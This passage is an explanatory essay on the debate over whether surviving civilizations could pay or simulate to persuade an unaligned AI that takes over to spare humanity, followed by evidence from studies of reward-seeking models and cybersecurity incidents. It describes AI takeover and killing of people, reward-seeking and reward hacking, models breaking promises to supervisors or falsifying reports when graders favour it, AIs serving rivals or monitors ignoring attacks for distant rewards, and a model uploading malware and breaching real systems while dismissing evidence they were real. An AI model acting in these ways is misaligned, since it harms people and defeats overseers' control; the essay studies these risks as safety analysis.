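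Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive run into a similar difficulty. A simulated AI that leaves people alone gets only an even chance of survival, whereas an AI that had won in base reality could otherwise expect to survive. If the AI counts every copy as itself, the scheme worsens its prospects. Matolcsi compares each simulated AI with one that never existed, so any chance of survival counts as a gain. Soares instead compares the AI's situation with one in which nobody had proposed the scheme. His objection therefore has some force against the terms for AIs that care only about their own fate, but not against the offer of planets.

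Matolcsi describes another awkward case, an AI that is miserable by nature but doesn't want to be shut down. It might regard the creation of more miserable AIs as a threat. He would refuse on principle to create them, but then a miserable AI in base reality could work out that it was not in one of his simulations and had nothing to gain by sparing people.

### What simulators might reward

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation may still not know what the simulators want. Soares sees no reason to expect them to reward kindness. They might reward the AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for making molecular corkscrews as well as paperclips. He considers the idea of kind simulators wishful thinking.

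Matolcsi answers that the Earth's own descendants have the most obvious interest in this moment of its history. He admits that the AI might think of so many other reasons to simulate the Earth that it would give up guessing and do as it liked. TsviBT, a commenter, suggested that by the same logic people should avoid offending the possible descendants of crows and whales, who might also be running simulations. Matolcsi thinks this case is much weaker, because he doesn't expect many future humans to simulate a world where crows build an industrial civilization and then reward the crows for treating baboons well.

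Most rival rewards would not cancel out a reward for sparing people. A simulator who rewards making corkscrews gives the AI a reason to make them, but it can do so with matter from other planets. Only simulators who rewarded AIs for harming people, or for wasting no time or matter on them, would give it a reason not to spare them. The objection does lower the probability the AI assigns to being rewarded for kindness. But it defeats the offer only if it lowers that probability below the threshold, or makes hostile simulators seem about as likely and as generous as friendly ones.

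### Do the simulations add anything?

After correcting his misreading, Soares narrowed his criticism to the simulations themselves. He argued in his summary of the discussion that they do nothing to influence an AI that cares about the world beyond its senses. Such an AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds, so only the payment matters to it. An AI that cares about its own experiences, averaged over copies, would see the simulations as a threat and ignore them. If the plan needs an AI foolish enough to respond anyway, people would have to make it foolish in exactly the right way, which Soares thinks is about as hard as making it safe.

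Matolcsi replied that his critics were too confident that the first AI to take over would be an ideal reasoner. He thinks there is a decent chance that it will follow something like causal decision theory, which he considers very common among people. Habryka disagreed, citing the way people respond to threats.

If Matolcsi is right about the AI, the simulations matter a great deal, because a causal reasoner won't trade with other worlds and has a reason to spare people only if it might be in a simulation. With the total reward fixed, adding the first simulation can change the AI's decision, but going from one to a million changes little. Soares's claim about AIs that care about the outside world therefore holds for those with logical decision theories but fails for a causal reasoner that is unsure whether it is in a simulation, even if it only wants paperclips.

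Simulations might also help the survivors trade with AIs in lost worlds, since the survivors would have to find out what those AIs wanted and which of them had spared people. Matolcsi thinks it about 50 percent likely that this would require some kind of simulation, in which case his proposal and the pure trade would be equivalent. Greenblatt notes that predicting what an AI would do without simulating it could avoid the moral problem of creating AIs with feelings.

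An AI that responds to simulations in this way may be easy to exploit. Greenblatt thinks that others could plausibly take everything it has, and people would then end up trading with them instead. One commenter doubted that such an AI could take over the world, since anyone could manipulate it with similar arguments. Another thought that people would have to design an AI specifically to be exploitable like this. Greenblatt replied to the second commenter that the proposal doesn't depend on cheating the AI, which gets more resources in expectation from the trade. Habryka still thought it unwise to fool a young superintelligence, because older ones would probably retaliate. Matolcsi denies that he is trying to fool it. He used the word "bamboozle" in the title because Soares had used it, and says that people in luckier worlds would simply be giving up resources to save people in unluckier ones,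 without any clever trick.

### Kindness and payment

Soares agreed in the discussion that if humanity survives in a fraction 1/*X* of reality and puts 1/*Y* of its universe there toward the AI's goals, the offer has some value to the AI as long as 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than the AI would lose by preserving people. He suspects that other bidders would offer more. In 2022 he had already granted that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star, though he guessed that people would get nothing. A commenter under the 2022 essay complained that much of it discussed getting half the universe and that it never refuted the case for a tiny share, between a millionth and a trillionth.

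Habryka defended the essay by arguing that decision theory can't increase the total share of reality that people control. People can give up part of what they win in one world to save people in another, but if they win nowhere, they have nothing to trade. Reasoning well about decisions doesn't by itself make an AI kind to people. It might still spare them if someone elsewhere can give it more than it would lose by sparing them, and will give this only to AIs that spare people.

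## Could surviving civilizations afford to pay, and would they?

The offer only works if some civilizations keep control of their AI, own enough to compensate an AI elsewhere for what it gives up, and want to do so. Soares doubted all of this. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he argued with Matolcsi and Greenblatt, mostly about how many such civilizations there are and how much they would care about ours.

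### A 20 percent chance and 20 percent of branches

In an earlier comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares guesses that whether humanity keeps control of AI is already "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other, and that people just don't know which way. He therefore rejects the step from a 20 percent chance of keeping control to success in a fifth of the branches of reality that grow out of the present. If that step were valid, each surviving world would have to give up resources on behalf of only four lost ones.

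An engineer might likewise give an old bridge a 20 percent chance of bearing a heavy truck because she doesn't know whether its steel is sound or corroded. She wouldn't expect 20 out of 100 identical bridges to hold, since nearly all would hold if the steel is sound and nearly all would fall if it is corroded. Similarly, controlling AI may be so easy that almost every branch survives, or so hard that almost none does. Few branches would need rescuing if it is easy, and few would be left to provide the resources for a rescue if it is hard.

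This matters less if the AI knows no more than its makers about whether civilizations like ours keep control. Suppose it assigns a 20 percent chance that they nearly always do and an 80 percent chance that they nearly always fail. If each civilization that keeps control runs one simulated takeover, the AI should put its chance of being in a simulation at 20 percent, the same as if a fifth of all branches had succeeded. If success was in fact impossible, no civilization ever honors the deal, and people survive only because the AI couldn't rule out that one would.

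An AI that could work out how hard the problem had been would have no such doubt. One commenter pointed out that it would need evidence to do so, including evidence about how capable humans are, and could be required to commit before gathering any. Another replied that superintelligent traders can take as long as they like to work things out. Matolcsi adds that simulators could give their simulated AIs falsely low estimates of humanity's odds, so that a real AI that reached a low estimate couldn't trust it.

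### The price of a star

Soares also worked out how rare survivors would have to be before they could buy nothing of value. Suppose humanity succeeds only if *k* quantum events, each as likely as a coin toss, all go its way. The share of branches that survive is then 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. If the survivors handed over everything they had, the AI's goals would gain about 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of a universe for each lost world. With 75 events, this is one part in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or roughly one star's share of the resources within reach. With more events, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for each lost world with everything they had.

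The number of tosses depends on how many stars there are. Twenty billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each would put the threshold at about 71 instead of 75, which hardly affects the argument. Matolcsi at first thought 2<sup>−75</sup> was Soares's estimate of humanity's chances and found it absurdly low. Soares explained that it was only the threshold for buying a star, and that he had not tried to estimate those chances.

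Matolcsi's proposed deal has a different threshold because the AI may lose much more than a star by delaying its expansion. The same arithmetic gives the maximum number of coin tosses that humanity could need to win with the survivors still able to cover the AI's loss. The figure for stored minds is Greenblatt's rough upper limit on what it would take to run scanned copies of people.

| What the survivors pay for | The AI's loss, as a share of its universe | Tosses affordable if they give everything | Tosses affordable if they give a millionth |
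|---|---|---|---|
| Running stored minds | 10<sup>−25</sup> | 83 | 63 |
| One star | 2<sup>−75</sup> | 75 | 55 |
| A year's delay, cosmic expansion alone | One in 5 billion | 32 | 12 |
| A year's delay, Matolcsi's allowance for rivals | One in 100 million | 26 | 6 |

If survivors gave a millionth of their resources, they could afford a star for each lost world even when they were far too rare to compensate the AI for a year's delay. If keeping people alive on Earth really does delay the AI by a year, just 7 to 13 unlucky tosses would make the deal unaffordable.

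### How far back to look for survivors

The share of branches with survivors depends on when the branches split off. Soares imagines people who have already seen the sky darken and can hear self-replicating factories approaching. Almost no branch that splits off at that moment contains survivors. Survivors are much more common in branches that split off decades earlier, because different people would have been born there and some of them might have handled AI better.

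But survivors in those older branches have less reason to save us in particular. They could choose among many lost populations and may prefer the ones most like themselves. Soares recalled a friend who lost a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. If people feel that distant from a version of themselves that split off a moment ago, they may feel little for a civilization that split off before they were born.

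Matolcsi would count humanity's branches from 200 years ago. He thinks the payers only have to be similar enough to us that people writing down this proposal here is evidence that people there would carry it out. Soares counts from about 12,000 years ago and doubts that even 1 percent of those branches succeed. He is willing to accept Greenblatt's figure that evolved life in general, most of it nothing like us, keeps control about 1 percent of the time. But he questions whether these beings would devote a millionth of their resources to saving strangers when they could save their own kin.

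### Small accidents and a life's work

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought that the idea of a nearly fixed outcome conflicted with Soares's career in AI safety. Which child a couple conceives depends on microscopic chance, so a quantum accident could easily have given Soares's parents a less able child. If all such accidents over the past 50 years change humanity's odds of survival by at most 2<sup>−75</sup>, Soares's life's work can't change them by more than that. Matolcsi said that someone who believed this would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

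For a rough estimate, Greenblatt supposed that a takeover would be one in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never been born. Greenblatt thought a much smaller effect would be surprising and might suggest that Soares should choose different work. A single toss 35 years ago, when Greenblatt guessed Soares was born, could have prevented the birth and so changed the odds by one in 10 billion. Changing 75 tosses could presumably have a larger effect. Even in the past ten years, about ten tosses might have spared Soares an illness and given him another week to work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so it would improve the odds by one in 10 trillion, which is still almost 4 billion times as large as 2<sup>−75</sup>.

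Soares replied that a fixed outcome is no reason to give up when nobody knows which outcome is fixed. He works for the sake of worlds that could still go either way, where his choices matter. He can also believe that, if Earth is doomed, it is doomed in nearly every branch. Greenblatt had noticed the same gap in the argument. The figure of one in 10 billion averages over different possibilities about how hard the problem is and how much Soares can help. The number of payers available to a lost world depends on which possibility is true, and could be far lower than the average.

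Both sides eventually gave some ground. Soares said that, counting from 50 years ago, fewer than 75 tosses would very likely have been enough to save humanity. Counting from 2024, in a world that is in fact doomed, his best guess was more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. Matolcsi called the dispute "not a terribly important point". He allowed that as few as one in a billion branches might survive, in which case safety work would still be worthwhile but a year's delay would be hard to pay for. Greenblatt agreed that one in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". With so few survivors, everything they owned would cover only half of what the AI would lose to cosmic expansion in a year.

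### An insurance pool

If humanity's own branches can't pay, other species might, through an insurance pool. This is an imagined agreement in which civilizations that keep control of their AI pay to save those that don't. The members never meet or sign anything. Each one reasons, before it knows its fate, that it would want such a pool to exist. Those that keep control then pay because of that earlier reasoning, like the stranded traveller who pays the driver after reaching town.

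Greenblatt's example in the discussion of Matolcsi's essay has three inhabited planets of equal measure. Each faces an independent 50 percent risk of AI takeover, and its people would give up to a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If the planets don't pool their risk, each has a 1/2 chance of surviving. If they do, a planet's people die only if all three planets lose control, because any planet that keeps control pays the AIs that took over elsewhere to spare the people there. The chance that all three lose is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, so each planet's chance of surviving rises to 7/8. A planet that would have refused to pay after winning gets no help if it loses.

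Soares's main objection is that the failures may not be independent. If one fact about computer science determines whether all three planets lose control, they all win or all lose, so no winner ever has a loser to save and each planet's chance stays at 1/2. Adding planets doesn't solve this. Suppose there is an even chance that all the planets share one fate and an even chance that their fates are independent. With three planets, each would have a 69 percent chance of being spared. With a thousand, that would rise to only 75 percent.

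Soares thinks this kind of correlation is likely. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, a much wiser civilization could have controlled its AI, but Earth was nowhere near able to. Other species that look about as competent as we do would then fail for the same reason. Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9 percent of such civilizations would fail, even if the problem turned out to be very hard. If 0.1 percent survived, each survivor would have 999 others to save. Giving one part in 100 million of its universe for each would take about one part in 100,000 in total. This is ten times what Greenblatt had earlier assumed evolved life would give, but only a hundredth of what the inhabitants of the three planets were willing to give.

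Soares also doubts that competent civilizations would join. He argues that people don't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor, though they might give him money out of kindness. A civilization that handles AI well could work out that it does by thinking a little longer, and would then have no reason to join a pool full of reckless ones. Greenblatt answered that a ten-year-old who hasn't started smoking would want to join, and that everyone gains by agreeing before they learn which group they are in. To Soares, this sounds like an agreement that holds only if nobody examines it closely. He thinks a civilization can't use its ability to reason while ignoring its own competence, because the two are too closely linked.

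Greenblatt replied that nobody would have to be fooled. Greenblatt understood Soares to put the risk of a takeover at about 85 percent, which leaves humanity about a 15 percent chance of being one of the civilizations that pay. A pool could consist entirely of civilizations with similar odds, and none of them would know in advance that it was a worse risk than the others.

Even a civilization that wanted insurance might prefer to buy it for other branches of its own history. Soares expects competent survivors to look for points where their history could have gone wrong and to pay for the branches where it did. For example, a small group of rebels might have nearly launched an AI too early. The survivors could work out fairly precisely what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer, which would be a more attractive deal than insuring a distant species.

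Greenblatt put the chance that insurance matters at perhaps 35 percent, or 20 percent on Soares's more pessimistic views, provided that others hadn't already paid enough out of kindness. Another commenter guessed a 30 percent chance that humanity would largely survive through some such trade if nothing cheaper saved it. These guesses depend mostly on how closely the failures of different civilizations are linked, which nobody has a way to measure.

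### Competing bids

An AI that trades with other worlds may have many trading partners to choose from. Soares imagines another AI, itself in a doomed branch, offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the local AI will turn one planet into staples. If that branch has more measure than the branches where humans survive, the other AI's offer could be worth more than the humans' offer.

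Most such bids don't conflict with the human one, just as most rewards that rival simulators might offer don't, because the AI can make staples on any planet. But they increase what the AI loses by delaying. If buyers offer two planets' worth of paperclips for each planet that the AI controls, it loses twice as many paperclips for every galaxy lost to delay. A human offer with a margin of 50 to 1 would still be worth accepting, but one that only just covered the original loss would not.

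Greenblatt accepted that some aliens might pay a fortune to perform rituals on humanity, but doubted that they would outbid everyone else. Competition is weaker for scanned minds, because the AI can copy them for free and sell them to several buyers. However, this does little to address concerns about what the other buyers would do with their copies.

### What Soares conceded

Soares's argument that simulators can only guess which AIs have arisen in base reality also affects how much they can pay. He compared their task to working out the past of a gas that started in one corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If one in a billion of humanity's related branches survived, that would use up about 30 coin tosses. If uncertainty in the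 simulators' guesses added another 50, the total would be 80, and they couldn't buy a star. Soares thought the uncertainty could easily reach 1,000 tosses.

Another commenter similarly argued that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible AIs, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and nobody could give ten planets to each. Matolcsi answered that no single civilization has to reward them all. Each one can use a quantum device to pick an AI at random and reward it. Across all the surviving branches, every kind of AI is then rewarded about as often as it arises.

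When the debate stalled, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and Soares accepted. They didn't need the judges, because Matolcsi convinced Soares that the argument was wrong while they were drafting the terms in private. The simulators run their simulations in an ordinary branch with plenty of measure, however uncertain they are. They could also avoid guessing by waiting until a young species in their own part of space was about to launch an unaligned AI, and using that species as their sample. An AI that can't tell which case it is in should accept the trade, because AIs as a group end up with more that way.

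Soares still held that the plan amounts to aliens buying the survivors. The simulators in the last example have found a real species, so they have no need to hide. They could openly buy the AI's makers for one star and give the makers a second star, instead of secretly testing the AI and paying it two stars for giving one to its makers. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to store copies of the people it had conquered.

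Soares expects a future of this kind to be strange rather than good. Some aliens might buy human minds and treat them well, while others would want them for their own purposes. He observed that people who promise to rescue other species rarely say they would first check whether those species would have done the same for them. This suggests that such people act out of kindness rather than a binding bargain, and aliens too may act mostly on their own inclinations. But he conceded that the share of aliens acting out of obligation was "not vanishingly small", contrary to what his earlier arguments had implied.

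Selling to any interested aliens also gives the AI less reason to leave people alive, since a buyer who wants only stored minds will pay just as much for them after everyone is dead. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations of invented civilizations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within its reach and would then need another reason to keep people safe.

### Who would pay

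Whether survivors would want to give up resources for a deal depends on what they value. Matolcsi wants to stop his friends and their children from being killed, and would gladly leave a few distant planets unused to save them in another world. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing across all worlds, would see this as a bad trade, because ten planets could hold ten times as many happy people as one, even if that one is Earth. Soares went further and guessed that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can enjoy more together than apart. On that view, spreading resources across worlds loses value even if the exchange is one for one.

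Matolcsi replied that people who disagree can pay out of their own share. Suppose the universe were divided equally among the 8 billion people now alive. Eighty of them would own one part in 100 million, which is what he allows for the AI's loss from a year's delay. Their combined share would be enough if humanity wins half of all worlds. If it wins 20 percent, 320 people would have to give everything they owned. If it wins 1 percent, about 8,000 would, or 8 million people could give a thousandth each. A worthwhile offer would have to be larger, since these amounts only cover the AI's loss. The calculation also depends on ordinary people owning the universe; if a few rulers controlled everything, the decision to pay would be theirs alone.

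A future in which no one was willing to pay would also trouble Matolcsi, because either everyone would have come to share one moral view or those who disagreed would not be free to act on theirs. He doesn't regard either as a good outcome. He was baffled that people who warn parents that AI will probably kill their children would object to spending a billionth of humanity's future resources to make this less likely.

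Even someone who cares more about people than resources may not want to pay. Habryka wasn't sure that paying an AI to spare the Earth in another universe was better than recreating the Earth in one's own, which seemed much easier. Soares suggested that distant members of an insurance pool might likewise rebuild the dead in simulations rather than pay whatever had killed them. The choice depends on whether a person rebuilt elsewhere counts as having survived. Greenblatt thinks that what happens in base reality probably matters under ordinary morality, and that helping aliens who would have done the same for us would be quite normal.

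One commenter doubted that any consistent set of values supports Matolcsi's offer. The commenter argued that someone who wants human society to continue somewhere already has that in the worlds where humans win, and that someone who wants as many Earths as possible should build more of them rather than ransom one from each AI. Matolcsi replied that the commenter was probably right and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he thinks of his moral views as factions in a parliament, and those that favor simply saving the Earth still hold far more than one in 100 million of the seats.

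His sympathies may shift further once the danger has passed, when he and his friends are safe and would gain nothing by giving up the planets. Another commenter expected future utilitarians to mind losing even a tiny fraction of their resources more than people today would, because they would be spending directly on what they valued most and would value each extra planet as much as the last. Whether a promise made today could bind such people is a separate question. Soares hopes that a humanity that reached the stars would buy the victims of other AIs and help them flourish, "not just out of reciprocity but out of kindness".

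## Would the first AI able to take over act on the offer?

Soares and his critics argued mostly about an AI that reasons almost perfectly. The first AI able to take over might instead be only a little more capable than its makers, act in a hurry and have goals that its training produced by accident. Such an AI could miss an offer that a perfect reasoner would accept, or accept one that a perfect reasoner would refuse. Experiments on current models give some evidence about how it might behave, though none tested the offer itself.

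### Deciding during a takeover

The AI has to make its most important choices about people early. Before it takes over, killing people may help it succeed, and just afterwards they may be in the way of its factories. Once it has moved most of its industry off the Earth, it gives up almost nothing by leaving them alone. But as Greenblatt worried, the AI may be least able to predict what distant civilizations would reward when it makes those early choices. An AI can be good enough at strategy and weapons to defeat humanity without being able to predict this.

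The simulation route requires less foresight, since a rough guess about the simulators is enough. It suits an AI that can defeat humanity and follow the argument but can't yet tell a simulation from reality. Nobody knows how long a rapidly self-improving AI would stay at that level of ability.

Under Matolcsi's proposal, an AI that kills a tenth of humanity loses one of the ten planets it would otherwise receive. That penalty is far too small to restrain an AI in the middle of a fight. Suppose the AI wants the whole reachable universe, which has about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars, and thinks there is a 50% chance it is in a simulation. Counting one planet per star, it should accept the penalty if the killing raises its chance of winning by more than one in 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Even if the full reward were a ten-millionth of all resources, the top of Greenblatt's range, the threshold would rise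 only to one in 100 million. No AI could estimate its odds that precisely during a war, so it would probably go ahead with an attack if it thought the attack might help at all. The offer is more likely to prevent killing after the resistance has ended.

A takeover could be slow and nonviolent. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes AIs whose work looks good but leaves their developers with little idea of what is going on. Such AIs might gain control by steering the project without their developers noticing, and would then have time to think about what to do with people. Even a hurried AI has some reason to spare people until it has decided, because killing them can't be undone.

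The AI may also dismiss the argument. Many people find no flaw in Bostrom's reasoning yet live as though it had nothing to do with them, and an AI that learned to reason from human writing might do the same. Training could strengthen this habit, because a model that kept stopping to wonder who was simulating it would finish fewer tasks. But an AI has a reason for suspicion that people lack, since it has spent much of its training in artificial settings that people built to score it. Being used to developers' tests may make it easier for the AI to believe it is in a simulation run by humanity's descendants, even though the two are different.

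### An AI that wants a good score

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores what the model does and training reinforces whatever scored well. A reward-seeking AI tries to do whatever its graders will score highly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A well-known game-playing program that made its boat spin in circles was hacking its reward, though it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a coding task but doesn't, because it expects a grader to catch it, is seeking reward while doing what its designers wanted. A simulation-based deal similarly relies on an AI that doesn't care about people behaving well because it thinks someone may be judging it.

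A reward-seeking AI is the most favorable case for the deal, partly because it already tries to work out who is scoring it and what they want. It may also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research expects that people could give many such AIs almost everything they want while giving up very little. If so, simulators could offer a high score instead of ten planets, and the number and wealth of surviving civilizations would hardly matter.

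The offer might be most persuasive after the takeover, when the AI's usual graders are gone. Redwood Research points out that it is unclear what seeking reward means to an AI once it has strong evidence that nobody is scoring it. The AI might fall back on other motives, or reflect on what it wants and reach an unpredictable answer. It might also act on the possibility that it is still in training. That would be close to what Matolcsi hopes for, as long as the AI thought the graders wanted people to live.

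However, an AI that wants so little has less reason to take over. Redwood Research expects it might do so anyway once force became a more reliable way to secure its reward than relying on unpredictable humans. The surviving people would be a danger to that reward, which is all it cares about. It wouldn't mind losing a few galaxies through delay, but it might mind even a small chance that someone would switch off its reward. Once it controls its own reward, simulators could influence it mainly through their power to reduce that reward, which Soares would call a threat.

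Many reward-seeking AIs may also care only about the score for their current task. Matolcsi lets the AI take as long as it needs to bind itself before anyone rewards it, but such an AI wouldn't care about a reward that arrives years later. The simulators would have to score it much sooner, before they could be sure that people were permanently safe.

### Incentives from a distance

An AI that can be swayed by rewards from strangers might also behave badly to get them. Redwood Research argues that whoever ends up in power will probably reward the AIs that helped them at least a little, because doing so would take very little of their resources. They could look back at what each AI did and reward it afterwards, or use simulations, as in Bostrom's anthropic capture. Even without receiving a message from them, an AI that expects a rival AI or a group of human conspirators to win might start working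 against its developers in the hope of a reward. An AI assigned to monitor another AI might ignore an attack for the same reason.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such an AI to a hungry dog. The dog obeys its trainer when that seems the best way to get food, but it is much less inclined to obey if it can reach spilled food. Matolcsi's offer does little to counter competing incentives, because it mostly concerns what the AI does after it has won. An AI could help a rival overthrow its developers, expecting one reward for helping and another for sparing the developers.

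Redwood Research considers it plausible but quite uncertain that a party who never communicates with an AI could influence it this way. The AI would have to work out who might control its reward in the future, what they wanted and how to help them without being caught. It would also have to care about rewards beyond its current task. Training discourages this habit only when serving a distant party lowers the AI's current score. After a takeover, no developer is left to lower the score, so this objection is much weaker when the AI is deciding whether to spare people.

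Developers might try to remove the trait. Redwood Research suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives that their developers control, and checking their written reasoning for signs that they are considering anyone else's. If this worked, it would protect against rivals' incentives, but an AI that took over anyway might ignore friendly simulators too. The precaution would still be worthwhile if it made a takeover much less likely.

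### What a model does when it learns what its grader wants

The best evidence on whether models act on beliefs about a judge comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. A model seeking reward and one doing what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too.

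They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that presented the new belief as fact. Stating the grader's preference in an instruction would have been less reliable, because a model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. In one trial, a model recognized a stated grader preference as a trap and chose what the company's leaders wanted instead.

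The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that another authority preferred the opposite, and the second copy learned the reverse. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The conflict mattered because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

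They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When two other authorities conflicted, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before the documents changed its beliefs,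 so the large effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

This gives the deal some support. A model that usually broke its word mostly kept it after learning, from documents alone, that its judge valued honesty. Matolcsi hopes that an AI will similarly learn from human writing that its judges may value mercy. But the documents described ordinary graders, which had scored the model throughout its training, whereas hypothetical simulators would never have given the AI anything. In that respect the simulators are more like the fictional European law, which the model had also encountered only in documents and which influenced it less than the grader did.

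The amount of text also matters. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference, far more than anyone has written about rewards for sparing people. In early experiments, models could often state the new belief when asked but failed to use it in their work. Even after the researchers changed their training method to make the belief more prominent, models seldom recalled it in some settings. An AI could similarly be able to explain Matolcsi's offer yet never think of it during a takeover.

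Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models with known motives. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified all three, but on the other tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

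The trend during training may not be universal. The increase in o3 was weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations, and the researchers couldn't rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favored one authority. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. It may be that only some kinds of reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking.

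The measurements also can't distinguish an AI that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The two may behave the same way during training. As Højmark and colleagues note, the second kind has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. A takeover would put an AI in that position, unless it believed that more powerful graders were still watching.

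### When an AI thinks its surroundings are fake

Models already show signs of suspecting that someone is judging them, though this suspicion does not always make them more careful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. The longer paper reports that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts from tests aimed at reward-seeking.

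*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Claude's developer Anthropic published in September 2026, examined four incidents in which models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information by hacking a fictional target. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

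In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code that programmers install. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions.

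Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of replays.

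Mythos 5's handling of small probabilities is a bad sign for the deal. When an interviewer asked how likely it was that the target was real, Mythos 5 said 5 percent. It had said that it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and when the interviewer asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most. In similar exchanges, after admitting that it might be causing real harm, it went back to being completely certain that it wasn't 56 percent of the time, and it stopped or scaled back only 7 percent of the time. A simulation-based deal may require an AI to change its plans because of a chance as low as 1 percent. An AI that reasoned as Mythos 5 did might persuade itself that the chance was zero.

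The comparison isn't exact, because Mythos 5 had nothing to gain from taking the small chance seriously. An AI that badly wanted planets might be as biased towards believing in the reward as Mythos 5 was towards finishing its task. The model's past choices also seemed to matter. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three steps earlier. An AI that had already begun a violent takeover might find it just as hard to change course.

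The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered that the internet was real, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack, and did so. Belief in a simulation was not the only cause of recklessness.

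In the exercises, nobody in the simulated world could get hurt, and the only apparent measure of success was finding the hidden information. Matolcsi's AI has to conclude instead that somebody in a simulated world is checking how it treats people. Thinking it is in a simulation can make an AI less careful unless it also expects a judge to reward care. The two o3 results fit this pattern, since the same checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it thought its grader valued.

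Talk of simulations could even do harm if the AI cared slightly about real people. It might have spared them for that reason alone, but treat them worse once it decided they were probably simulated. If it expected the simulated people to have no experiences, as Matolcsi would prefer, it would have even less reason to treat them well. The hope of a reward would have to make up for this lost concern.

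### From current models to a more capable AI

Some of these weaknesses may disappear. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined in its newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so it is hard to know how they would have behaved on the real internet.

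An AI that weighed evidence more fairly might take a small chance of a reward more seriously, but it might also be better at spotting a simulation. It would be closer to Soares's ideal reasoner, so arguments about what such a reasoner would accept would matter more than the habits of today's models. Its goals might also differ. Redwood Research doubts that AIs capable of taking over will still be seeking reward, because competition and their own reflection may push them towards more ambitious aims. A single copy with such an aim might spread it to others through shared notes or messages. The easily provided high score that would have satisfied the original AI would then no longer be enough.

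No one has watched a model decide what to do with people after defeating them. Researchers could stage such a takeover and see whether the model spared everyone, but a model that suspected a test might behave well only because it expected its developers to be watching. That would spoil the result in most safety research, but it is the behavior people would want from a simulation-based deal. The experiment still couldn't show whether a far more capable AI would suspect a test after a real victory.

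## Does a public pledge made now help, and could it do harm?

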